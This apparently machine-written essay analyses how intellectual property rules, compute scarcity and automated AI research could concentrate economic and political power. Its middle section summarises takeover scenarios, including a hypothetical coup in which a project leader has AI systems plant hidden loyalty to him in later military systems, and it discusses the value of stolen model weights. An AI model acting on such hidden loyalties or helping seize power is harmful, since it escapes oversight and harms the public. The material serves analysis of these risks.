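# Intellectual property and the concentration of power when AI does the research

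## Intellectual property and automated research: the basics

Intellectual property (IP) is a set of legal rights to exclude others from using an invention, a creative work or confidential information. Legislatures designed these rights for research done by people, slowly and at great expense. In automated research, AI systems choose and carry out most of the steps, while people set the goals and check the results. If that becomes the normal way to find new materials, drugs and chip designs, the companies that control the best AI systems could produce a large share of the world's discoveries.

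IP rules would then affect who gets paid, and could also help or hinder a concentration of power, in which a small group gains lasting control over others that rivals, courts, voters or states can no longer check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists concentrated scientific power among the dangers of automating science, although King is an enthusiast whose team built one of the first robot scientists. It is unclear whether different rules would disperse such power or only move it from the holders of legal rights to the owners of scarce inputs such as computer chips.

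### Why knowledge is unusual property

A tonne of lithium salt can go into only one batch of batteries, but every factory in the world can use the recipe for a better battery at the same time. Economists call this property of knowledge non-rivalry. Knowledge also tends to have low excludability, which means that its owner struggles to keep non-payers from using it. A competitor can buy the battery and analyse what is inside, and employees who know the recipe change jobs. But excludability is partly a matter of choice. Patents and locked laboratories raise it, and so does letting customers query an AI model over the internet without giving them its weights, the trained numbers that make it work.

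The usual economic argument for patents starts from the idea that markets left alone will underpay inventors, because many people can use an invention at once and the inventor may be unable to stop them. The problem is one of appropriability, the share of an innovation's total value that the innovator keeps. Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, trace the argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who made this point in 1962.

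Suppose a firm could develop a better battery recipe by spending $20 million on research, and ten manufacturers could use it. The recipe is worth $10 million to the manufacturer with the most to gain, $9 million to the next, and so on down to $1 million. Sharing it costs nothing, so the best outcome is for all ten to use it, which yields $55 million of value for $20 million of research. But if all ten can copy it freely, none of them will pay for it, and the firm, expecting this, won't do the research.

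If the firm has an exclusive right and charges every manufacturer the same fee, its most profitable fee is $5 million. Six manufacturers pay, so the firm collects $30 million and makes $10 million after research costs, while the six keep $15 million of benefit. The other four go without, losing $10 million of benefit that they could have had at no extra cost to anyone. Society gains $25 million overall, which is less than the ideal $35 million but much more than zero.

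The basic trade-off in IP is that the exclusion that pays for a discovery also limits its use. The loss can be larger than in the example, because one of the four excluded manufacturers might have used the recipe to develop something better, which economists call follow-on innovation. A government could avoid the loss by paying the $20 million itself and letting everyone use the result, but then officials would have to know which recipes are worth looking for. According to Cuntz and colleagues, a distinctive strength of patents is that they leave this choice to the people and companies at the technological frontier, who know the opportunities best.

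Patents are also less central in practice than in textbooks. The surveys that Cuntz and colleagues review suggest that companies often get more of their return from being first to market, from secrecy, and from sales, service and brand than from patents. This varies a lot by industry, and the differences have held steady over decades. Being first to market matters most in electronics, where products age quickly, and patents matter most in the life sciences.

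### Four kinds of protection

Three bodies of law and one private arrangement largely determine who controls the results of automated research. The table gives the usual rules in the United States and Europe, without their many exceptions.

| Protection | What it covers | How long it lasts | Must the owner publish? | Does it bind someone who finds the same thing independently? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
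| Patent | New, useful and non-obvious products, materials and processes | Usually 20 years from filing | Yes, normally about 18 months after filing | Yes, with narrow exceptions for some earlier users |
| Trade secret | Valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret | As long as the secret holds | No; publication ends the protection | No |
| Copyright | The expression in texts, images and software code, but not the ideas or facts behind it | Commonly the author's life plus 70 years; for US company-made works, up to 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first | No | No |
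| Contract | Whatever the parties agree | As long as they agree | No | No; it binds only the parties |

The last column matters most when machines do the research. Trade secret law forbids stealing a recipe or breaking a promise to keep it secret, but it lets a competitor work the recipe out alone, or buy the product and analyse it. Only a patent stops someone who makes the same discovery independently. When two teams of human researchers reach the same result within months of each other, it is unusual enough to be remarked on. This will probably happen more often when two companies put the same question to similar AI models trained on much the same published science.

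In exchange for that reach, patents are harder to get than the other protections. The invention must be new and must not have been obvious to an ordinarily skilled person in the field. Small changes in these tests can matter a great deal. As Cuntz and colleagues recount, American courts looked for a "flash of creative genius" until 1952, when Congress replaced that judge-made test with non-obviousness, which better suited the routine, large-scale research of corporate laboratories. Some knowledge cannot be patented at all, including mathematical theorems as such. Copyright in a published proof covers only its wording, so the theorem enters the public domain, the stock of knowledge that anyone may use without permission or payment.

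A company can combine these protections. An AI developer might patent a training method, hold copyright in its software, keep its model's weights as a trade secret and bind its customers by contract. It can't patent a piece of information and also keep it secret. Cuntz and colleagues distinguish between inventions in AI itself, inventions that people make with AI as a tool, and inventions that an AI makes with little or no human input. A developer can hold rights both in its AI and in inventions made with it, but its rights in a model don't automatically give it rights in what a customer discovers with that model. Whether anyone can patent an invention of the third kind depends on whom the law counts as the inventor, and many countries require the inventor to be human.

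### How far AI has automated research by late 2026

"AI does the research" can describe very different systems. King uses the term "scientific assistant" for a system that searches papers or writes analysis code under close human direction. An agentic system plans and runs a multi-step computational study and doesn't need a laboratory. A self-driving laboratory chooses, performs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain. King reserves the name "AI Scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses and revises them based on the results. His robot Adam did this in the 2000s in a narrow area of yeast genetics. King judges that most systems now used in science still automate a single task.

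The AI companies have gone further in their own field, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. Its estimate, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, used ratings from its own models. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year, on a scale devised by the nonprofit Epoch AI, according to Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 AI agents were active on the company's main internal research platform at any one time. Claude did not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work that Anthropic measured.

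A second figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic reported there on October 26 that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and that the average engineer's daily output of code in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company did not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or say how much of the code went into use without human edits. Volume of code is also a poor measure of research. The 26% figure is more relevant here because it concerns who leads the work.

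Outside evidence suggests the change is real. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written by an independent evaluation group with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Readers can't retrace the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, telling METR that the material was confidential and might help other developers move faster. Companies protect trade secrets in this way, and this one is partly a product of automated research.

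Anthropic also has a commercial reason for caution. According to Montoro, its registration statement describes a loop in which each version of Claude helps build the next by running experiments, preparing training data and writing code. The company credits this loop with "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources, and counts these multipliers among the biggest structural advantages in frontier AI.

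Software and AI research are well suited to automation, and other fields may not automate as quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) models AI's effect on a field as depending on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how tight the remaining bottlenecks are. If a drug needs two years of design and then eight years of testing, an AI that designs it in an afternoon cuts the programme from ten years to eight. If the testing could also be done by computation, the whole programme might take a week.

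Mathematics comes close to that second situation. Mathematicians settle claims by proof rather than experiment, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Medicine is still in the first situation, because a new drug has to go through clinical trials in patients. Cuntz and colleagues note that these trials take many years and often fail.

The contrast matters for IP because it determines how much there is left to pay for. Cuntz and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which AI entirely replaces human inventors and the law refuses patents on AI's inventions. They argue that innovation would not suffer if there were no equipment to buy beforehand and no product to develop afterwards, because inventions would then be free and nobody would need a reward for making them. In practice, someone has to fund the trials, and the AI systems themselves can be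 expensive to run. Cuntz and colleagues therefore think it improbable that research and development will become so cheap that the appropriability problem vanishes. That looks right for drugs, but it is much less clear for a theorem or for software that an AI can write and test by itself.

### One discovery, five claimants

Batteries lie somewhere between theorems and drugs. Suppose a battery manufacturer wants an electrolyte, the liquid that carries charged particles between a battery's two electrodes, that will let a car charge in ten minutes in freezing weather. It gives the problem to a leading AI model that it rents over the internet. The model searches the published chemistry, simulates several million mixtures over a weekend and recommends twenty. The manufacturer's chemists make all twenty, and the fourteenth works. It adds $100 million a year to the profit that someone can make from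 batteries. Who should get the money?

The manufacturer, as the user, has the most obvious claim. It chose the problem, paid for the search, did the lab work and owns the factory. If its chemists did enough to count as inventors, it can apply for a patent and charge other firms for a licence.

The model owner is the company that controls access to the AI model and its weights. It can reply that its model narrowed millions of candidates to the twenty that the chemists tested. It has no automatic right to the recipe, but it wrote the manufacturer's contract for using the model, which could include a royalty on discoveries. It could also charge more for the next search, or search for electrolytes for its own business.

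The simulations ran on chips supplied by the compute owner, whoever owns or has contracted for the data centre. This may be the same company as the model owner. The compute owner contributed no chemistry and has no legal claim to the recipe. But if a weekend of computing can yield $100 million a year, the price of that computing is likely to rise, particularly when few others have any to sell, so the compute owner can take a share of the return without holding a patent.

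Three months later, a rival battery manufacturer asks another AI model a similar question and gets the same mixture. If the first manufacturer kept its recipe secret, the rival is free to use the mixture and reduce the $100 million through competition. If the first manufacturer has already applied for a patent and later obtains it, the rival will have to pay to use the mixture or stop using it, even though it copied nothing.

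The public also has a claim, which is easy to overlook because nobody presses it. The model learned its chemistry from decades of published research, much of it funded by taxpayers. Drivers would gain most if every manufacturer could use the electrolyte at once and competition passed the $100 million on to them as cheaper batteries. A patent can delay that by up to 20 years, and a well-kept secret perhaps longer.

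These claims can't all succeed in full, and the manufacturer decides first. It can file a patent application, which will normally be published about 18 months later for every rival to read, or it can keep the recipe secret. Secrecy is harder than it used to be, because the recipe may also be stored in the logs of a computer system that the manufacturer doesn't own.

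## How returns to research become power

High profits, a large market share, and power that others can't check can quite easily exist without one another, though arguments about AI and power often conflate them. For example, a battery recipe worth $100 million a year would make its owner rich, but it wouldn't let the owner tell anyone else what to do.

The battery manufacturer could earn its $100 million profit with a small market share, selling one car battery in fifty. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only one that makes the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, yet the Dutch government has kept it from selling them to China for years. Some people have taken power without profits or customers. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar also notes that Walmart,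 the company with the largest revenue in the world, has revenue equal to about 0.6% of world GDP. That figure overstates Walmart's share of the economy, because revenue includes the cost of everything it buys from other companies.

Power concentration means lasting control by a small group, beyond the reach of the usual checks. One test is whether any of those checks would still work if the group did something that most people opposed. If customers could go to a rival, a court could issue an order that would be enforced, voters could remove the officials who protect the group, or a state could tax it, break it up or take it over, then the group is powerful but its power isn't concentrated in this sense. The control also has to outlast the advantage that produced it, so a patent that expires after 20 years isn't enough by itself.

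Hadshar means something more extreme, a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A company that had escaped its own government's control, while other countries carried on as before, would meet the looser definition but not Hadshar's. The looser definition is more useful here because IP rules could plausibly help a company become that powerful.

### Two scenarios

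Hadshar imagines a company called Apex AI, whose AI becomes able to do AI research as well as human scientists in 2029. Rivals are only months behind. The US government, fearing China, merges American AI development into one secret project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal tax. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict collapse if he does, and he drops the idea. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their systems draft the proposals and evaluate them.

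*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a hypothetical coup. In 2030, the US government puts a Dr Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state.

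Secrecy plays a large part in both stories, and neither involves patents. Reeves doesn't make a profit, so research returns are only one route to this kind of power.

This route from research returns to power depends on five premises: automated research yields large returns, a few owners can exclude others from them, the returns give those owners a growing lead, some discoveries give military, cyber or political leverage, and nobody responds in time. No single author states the premises in quite this form.

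### Large returns

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. AI developers become roughly ten times more efficient each year at running a model of a given ability, and the computing power for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. The number of AI researchers they could run therefore grows about 25-fold a year. If humans and AI each contributed one unit of research effort this year, humans would contribute 1.04 units next year and AI would contribute about 25. The paper concludes that a century's worth of technological progress would probably arrive in less than ten years.

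Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* accepts that AI that could do all research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but argues that other uses of the same AI would add more. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that growth and public research for roughly another 0.2, so organised research explains only about a fifth of it. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, which gives firms less reason to use their AI for research.

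Epoch AI adds that research is harder to automate than it looks. It went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of them. It argues that by the time AI can do the other eight, it will also be able to do most ordinary jobs. That may well hold for medicine, but AI research was being automated ahead of the rest of the economy by August 2026, when Claude was leading about a quarter of that research at Anthropic.

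The spending figures are harder to dismiss, although they come from a world where researchers were scarce, and it's unclear how far they apply to one with 25 times as many each year. If Epoch AI is right, model owners will earn most of their money by renting out AI workers. That could be a lot of money, since Hadshar puts the world's yearly spending on human labour at roughly $50 trillion. So the argument about power holds despite the objection, but patents on discoveries would matter less, and the trade secrets that protect the models would matter more.

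### Exclusion

To collect these returns, a company has to keep others from offering the same thing. In its work on coups, Forethought compares frontier AI to a natural monopoly, an industry with enormous upfront costs and a low cost of serving each extra customer. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. Companies also use new models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought expects companies to hold back the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, for much longer.

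Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this market power could turn into political power if advanced AI continues to need both huge capital and proprietary knowledge. Carvalho adds in a footnote that the mechanism depends on how easy and cheap it is to catch up with the leading models.

Developers have often caught up with the leader quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, some using several times less computing power. According to *Stanford Report US Losing Ground to China in AI Global Usage Growing*, an account of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, American and Chinese models frequently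 traded the top places on benchmarks.

But Epoch AI doubts that a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can keep up this way. Ideas and staff move in both directions, so they help the leader too. Distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, probably narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. Models with openly released weights have trailed the best closed ones by a roughly constant lag. Both sides can cite this as evidence, since the followers have kept pace without catching up. But if AI research speeds up, the same six-month lag will mean a larger difference in ability.

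Exclusion is also fragile, because so much of the value sits in one set of files. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, imagine a model that cost $1 trillion to train and estimate the value of a stolen copy of its weights to a second company. They assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition halves the profits, and that the second company takes between 10% and 50% of the market. On those assumptions the copy is worth $50 billion to $750 billion. They give $1.5 trillion as the upper figure, which seems to leave out the halving. A reader objected that two competitors can undercut each other until much more than half of the profit is gone, which would reduce the copy's value to the second company but increase the original owner's loss.

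### Reinvestment

A large income matters more if it buys a larger lead. Forethought suggests the front-runner could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. Buying chips requires no conspiracy, and Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November 2026.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institute RAND, works out when such a lead would feed itself. The model has a leading and a following economy. Where chips are plentiful, and leaving aside the case in which AI directly speeds up its own improvement, the gap between them widens if

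*learning × uptake > diffusion × saturation*

Learning is how fast wider use of AI improves it, and uptake is how fast better AI leads to wider use. Diffusion is how fast the follower closes the technology gap, and saturation is how fast the gap in use closes on its own. The lead grows if learning times uptake exceeds diffusion times saturation. Sytsma's central estimate for diffusion is 0.15 a year, taken from older studies of how quickly research knowledge loses its value. With saturation at 0.2, diffusion times saturation is 0.03. If learning and uptake are both 0.15, their product is 0.0225 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead grows without limit. A shortage of chips doesn't necessarily help the follower, since the richer economy can buy more of them.

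Nobody has measured learning or uptake for advanced AI, so Sytsma's simulations use a random value between 0 and 1 for each. With diffusion and saturation set as in this example, about 86% of such draws would give a growing lead. The simulations therefore show that economic dominance is possible, but not how likely it is. Sytsma presents them as a description of how the system behaves rather than a forecast.

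In its article on broad automation, Epoch AI objects to the idea of runaway progress because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers will be waiting for results. Epoch AI borrows a figure for how well machines can replace labour in American manufacturing. If thinking can replace computing no better than that, a burst of progress from software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is evidence that a speed-up has begun, but it doesn't show how long a speed-up can last.

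Another objection comes from Forethought's own *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which argues that a leading economy could end up producing nearly everything, but that the spread of technology might well prevent it. AI needs factories, raw materials and people to be useful, and most of these are outside any one country. American AI might teach German workers to build better robots, for example, but the factories and the robots would be in Germany. Stopping this spread would take a large, coordinated effort, and American companies would be competing to sell the services their government was trying to withhold.

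A single company would find it easier to coordinate, but it would start with much less capital. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that had bought $1 trillion of it and could double that stock every month would own $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought thinks machines probably won't reproduce that quickly as soon as AI matches people, though a later note says this has become more plausible if AI itself first improves rapidly.

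### Leverage

Forethought worries about discoveries in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking because, unlike a faster-charging battery, they could help someone take over a government. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) raises a similar concern about rival states, warning that AI will soon be powerful enough for repression on an unprecedented scale and could alter the balance of power among nations. Carvalho describes a less overt form of leverage. If most firms in a country depend on a few AI companies for their thinking, those companies can threaten to cut the country off, which would have an effect like that of a national strike.

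A group that designs a weapon still has to build it, test it and hide the factory. Rivals with similar AI may also find the same design, or a defence against it, and Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same abilities. These limits seem to hold for most discoveries. They are weaker for hacking, which needs no factory, and weaker still where a small force is enough to take power. Hadshar points out that tiny groups have won coups by keeping everyone else confused or frightened until it was too late to act together.

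A company that found a way into every army's computers would be very unlikely to patent the method, because the patent would make it public. Trade secret law is the part of IP law that matters for discoveries like this.

### Slow responses

States can tax, regulate or seize companies, including AI companies. Carvalho recalls that governments nationalised or took control of factories in major wars, and that Henry Ford's plants switched from making cars to making bombers. After a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others. A state could also cut the power to the buildings where a model runs or send police to them, however valuable the model is.

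People who expect power to concentrate anyway have two answers. One is that technology could change too fast for regulators to keep up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. At that rate, a five-year antitrust case would span fifty years' worth of ordinary technological change. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that the leading companies understand what they are building better than regulators do, so a regulator could start late as well as move slowly.

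The other answer is that governments may not want to act. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares the future to countries that live off oil, whose rulers can neglect the population because their revenue doesn't come from taxing its work. If AI does most of the work, rulers everywhere could be in that position, and the Apex scenario relies on the same idea. This is a danger to voters, but it is a poor example of a weak state, because a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies is evidently still able to tax them.

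State action is therefore a good reason to doubt that a company will rule the world, but not that somebody will. Seizing the leading AI project puts its abilities in the hands of whoever runs the government, or of a Dr Reeves. Hadshar acknowledges that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to grab power and easier for officials to do so.

The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, but 17% would be high for an outcome this bad.

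### Where IP rules act: a simple model

IP rules bear mostly on exclusion and reinvestment. A small model makes it easier to see how. Suppose that one company is ahead of its nearest rival and that, each year, its lead is multiplied by

*(1 + a) × (1 − d)*

where *a* is what the leader gains by reinvesting its returns and *d* is the share of the lead that it loses to diffusion, as rivals copy, hire, buy or rediscover what it knows. Let *a* be 0.2. If *d* is 0.1, the factor is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the lead grows by 8% a year. If *d* is 0.25, the factor is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, and the lead shrinks by 10% a year. The lead holds steady when *d* equals *a*/(1 + *a*), which here is one sixth, or about 0.17. Sytsma's central figure for diffusion, 0.15, measures something slightly different, but if it is even roughly right for *d*, the leader is close to the dividing line and a modest change in the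 rules could tip the result.

IP rules mainly change *d*. Strong trade secret law lowers it, and so do contracts that forbid customers from training rival models on a model's outputs. Freedom for staff to change employers raises it. A patent has both effects, because it publishes the invention but forbids rivals from using it.

The rules can also change *a*. If rivals can copy a discovery, the leader earns less from it and has less to reinvest. But the leader also uses other people's discoveries. If those become free, it may gain the most, because it has the most computing power to exploit them. The table shows what could happen to a lead that starts at 12 months.

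| Change in the rules | *a* | *d* | Yearly factor | Lead after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: strong exclusion | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.08 | 26 months |
| Rivals can copy more | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 4 months |
| Rivals can copy more, and the leader earns less | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.825 | Under 2 months |
| Everyone can copy a little more, and the leader makes the best use of it | 0.3 | 0.15 | 1.105 | 33 months |

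In the last row, diffusion rises by half, but the lead still grows faster than it did under strong exclusion. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to disperse power by weakening IP. All the numbers are invented, so the table can't show which row is realistic, but it does show that knowing how a reform changes *d* isn't enough to tell whether it will slow the lead's growth.

Diffusion can also change while the law stays the same. A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on LessWrong pointed out that people leak secrets and that a fully automated laboratory would have no people in it, so there would be no employees for a rival to hire and no human spies. If so, automation might lower *d* more than any statute could raise it, at least until somebody stole the model weights.

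The model treats *a* and *d* as fixed, although a bigger lead might bring in more to reinvest and also give rivals more to copy. It includes only one rival and ignores whether anyone would still pay for the research under weaker rules. It also represents the lead as a single number. In an essay that shares its title with the RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma warns that a follower can close the gap in what its models can do and remain far behind in data centres and in putting AI to use. IP rules affect the gap in knowledge much more than the gap in data centres.

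Leverage and the response of states are also missing, and they could matter more than the growth rate. In the table's second row, the lead shrinks but stays above six months for six years. If a six-month lead is enough to find and use something like a way into an army's computers, a leader whose advantage is fading has several years to make it permanent and a good reason to hurry.

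## Who captures the value of a discovery: legal rights and compute

How much a company can reinvest depends on how much of each discovery's value it keeps. The rest may go to the public as lower prices or to another company that contributed no ideas.

### The innovator's share

As a fraction, appropriability is

*appropriability = value the innovator receives ÷ value everyone receives, innovator included*

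Both amounts cover the whole life of the innovation, with later years counting for less, before subtracting the cost of the research. In the earlier example of a battery recipe with a $5 million fee, the inventing firm collected $30 million and its six customers kept $15 million, so appropriability was 30/45, or two thirds. The firm's $30 million was only about 55% of the $55 million that the recipe would have yielded if all ten manufacturers had used it.

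Across a whole economy, innovators seem to keep a tiny share of the value of their innovations. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates the share at about 2.2% for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001. The estimate comes from applying a model to national statistics on productivity and profits, not from adding up the earnings of individual inventions. In the model, an innovation lowers costs, and the innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit, which shrinks as rivals copy the innovation or overtake it. Buyers get the rest of the saving through lower prices.

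The 2.2% is an average over nearly everything that raised productivity, including better management and ideas that nobody tried to own, so it is a poor guide to how much value the owner of a patented drug captures. It counts profits but not inventors' salaries. It also comes from an economy in which many firms could copy one another.

Companies probably capture a larger share of the value of research that they pay for and direct. *Innovation*, a survey of the field by Bryan and Williams (2021), cites an estimate that the return to society from such research is at least twice the return to the firm, which would leave the firm with up to half. If automated research produces a century of progress in a decade, even 2% of the value would give a company a fortune to reinvest.

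### Why markets underpay for knowledge

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave three reasons why markets underpay for research: knowledge is easy to share, it is hard to keep others from using it, and research is risky.

Risk is a problem because nobody will sell insurance against a failed experiment. An insured researcher would have less reason to succeed, just as a warehouse owner with too much fire insurance has less reason to buy sprinklers. A large company can run many small projects and use the profits from the successes to cover the losses from the failures, but Arrow thought this was only a partial remedy.

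Discoverers struggle to keep the value of their discoveries partly because knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't tell what a discovery is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it, no longer needs to pay. A buyer who has to commit before seeing it might offer the average value of similar discoveries, which is too little for the best ones.

Legal rights let a discoverer capture only part of a discovery's value. Arrow imagines tests showing that a metal resists heat. Everyone who uses the metal for that reason should pay the discoverer. A second inventor who tests related metals because of the result should also pay, and so should anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. A patent law that collected all these payments would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle". Real patent law isn't designed to collect them all, so basic research, which is useful mainly for further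 research, gets the least support from the market.

Renting out an AI model avoids the problem of selling a secret, because the customer buys a search before anyone knows the answer. But the usual price depends on how much text the model reads and writes, so a weekend's search costs the same whether it finds nothing or an electrolyte worth $100 million a year. Unless the contract adds a royalty, the model owner, like Arrow's seller, collects an average price for answers of very unequal value.

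Firms can also gain more from research than society does. Bryan and Williams point out that inventors racing for the same prize ignore the harm they do to each other's chances. If ten firms each spend $5 million looking for one patentable molecule, and any of them would have found it alone, $45 million is wasted. A heart drug slightly better than the existing ones might also take nearly the whole market while adding little to anyone's health. Races for the same discovery could become common when every firm can rent the same AI model. For research done by people, though, the evidence Bryan and Williams review still suggests that society gains much more than the firms do.

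Arrow also compared the incentives of a monopolist with those of an outsider. Suppose a protected monopolist earns $40 million a year, and a new process would cut its costs and raise its earnings to $100 million. The process is worth $60 million a year to the monopolist, because it already earns $40 million without it. An inventor who licensed the same process to a competitive industry could collect the full $100 million. Arrow accepted that monopoly may make it easier to keep the value of an invention, but a monopolist's existing profits give it less reason to invent. A company that used AI to dominate an industry might then innovate more slowly, at least if no competitor could enter.

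Near the end of the paper, Arrow remarks that the firm needn't be the basic unit of invention. He suggests that individual talent probably matters more than the firm, and that if researchers could rent their equipment, funders could contract with a much wider variety of people. Cloud computing is roughly this kind of rental. Whether it spreads the rewards of research depends on what the owners of the equipment charge.

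### How the owners of scarce assets profit

Value that an innovator fails to keep may go to other firms rather than to the public. In *Profiting from technological innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) asked why innovators so often earn little while customers, imitators and other firms do well. Winter, in *The Logic of Appropriability*, credits Teece with filling a significant gap in the theory on this question.

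Teece argues that know-how earns nothing by itself. Someone has to combine it with what he calls complementary assets, such as a factory, a sales force or a repair network.

Who captures the value of an innovation depends on how easily others can imitate it. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of an earlier paper, gives the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of knowledge that is easy to protect. Its example of knowledge that is almost impossible to protect is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best plan under a set of limits. Ease of imitation depends on both the law and the technology, since a rival can copy written instructions more easily than a skill that people learn by doing.

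If imitation is hard, the innovator can do well without owning a factory. It can license the invention to someone who has one, or take its time building its own. If imitation is easy, the innovator can't keep others from using the invention, and the profit depends on the complementary assets. Running shoes are made on general-purpose equipment that any manufacturer can buy, so a shoe design that anyone may copy should soon be cheap. But if the product needs a specialised asset in fixed supply, the firms that want to sell the product have to bid against each other for the asset, and their profits go to its owner. Teece thought that an owner with a complete monopoly on such an asset could conceivably get all the profit from an innovation it had no part in.

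Teece's main example is the CAT scanner, which builds up a picture of the inside of the body from X-rays. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was complicated, and hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing, which General Electric and a smaller firm, Technicare, were better equipped to provide than EMI. Competitors could also take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric was taking orders for its own by 1976, and EMI lost the lead in 1978. In 1979, EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI. New federal controls on hospital spending had also contributed to EMI's trouble by shrinking the market.

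Teece's argument implies that weakening IP can work against dispersing power. An innovator that can't rely on legal protection has to acquire the scarce assets itself, and so own more of the supply chain. It can even profit from an idea that it gives away, by buying the assets before announcing the idea. For example, the discoverer of an unpatentable electrolyte could first buy the mine that supplies its rarest ingredient. Weak rights therefore favour companies with enough capital to buy these assets, and the leading AI companies have, or can raise, a great deal of capital.

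Several assets could play this role in automated research.

| Asset | What people need it for | What keeps it scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Searching for discoveries, and running those that are software | A handful of companies make the most advanced chips |
| Laboratories | Checking that a molecule or material works | Equipment, skilled staff and queues for shared facilities |
| Clinical trials | Showing that a drug is safe and effective | Patients, money and years of waiting |
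| Proprietary data | Adapting a model to one firm's machines or customers | The firm's unwillingness to share it |
| Distribution | Reaching buyers | Existing contracts and the habits of customers |

Compute doesn't fit neatly into Teece's categories. He treats general-purpose assets as easy to obtain, but advanced AI chips are both general-purpose and scarce. The same chip can be used to search for electrolytes one day and antibiotics the next. The owner of scarce compute could therefore take a share of the value of discoveries in every field, while the owner of a specialised factory can profit from only one kind of product.

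### A two-by-two example

Suppose a discovery is worth 100 in total to its users, and the sole holder of something they need can charge them 50. (The holder can't get the full 100 because it doesn't know how much each user would pay.) Users need compute to use the discovery, and they also need permission if someone holds an exclusive right to it. Competing sellers of compute charge only their costs, which we assume are zero for simplicity.

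| | Competitive compute | Concentrated compute |
|---|---|---|
| **No exclusive right** | Users keep 100 | Compute owner takes 50; users keep 50 |
| **Exclusive right** | Right holder takes 50; users keep 50 | Separate owners take 25 each, or one owner takes 50; users keep 50 |

In the bottom right corner, users need both permission and compute from a monopolist. If one company controls the permission and another controls the compute, neither can earn anything without the other, and they split the 50 evenly if they have equal bargaining power.

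If the exclusive right is abolished and compute is competitive, the users' share rises from 50 to 100. If one company controls compute, users gain nothing, because the former right holder's 25 goes to the compute owner, which then has 50. If the compute owner already held the right, nothing changes. Removing a legal right therefore disperses value only where the other inputs are competitive. Breaking up the compute monopoly while keeping the right doesn't help users either, since the right holder can then take the whole 50.

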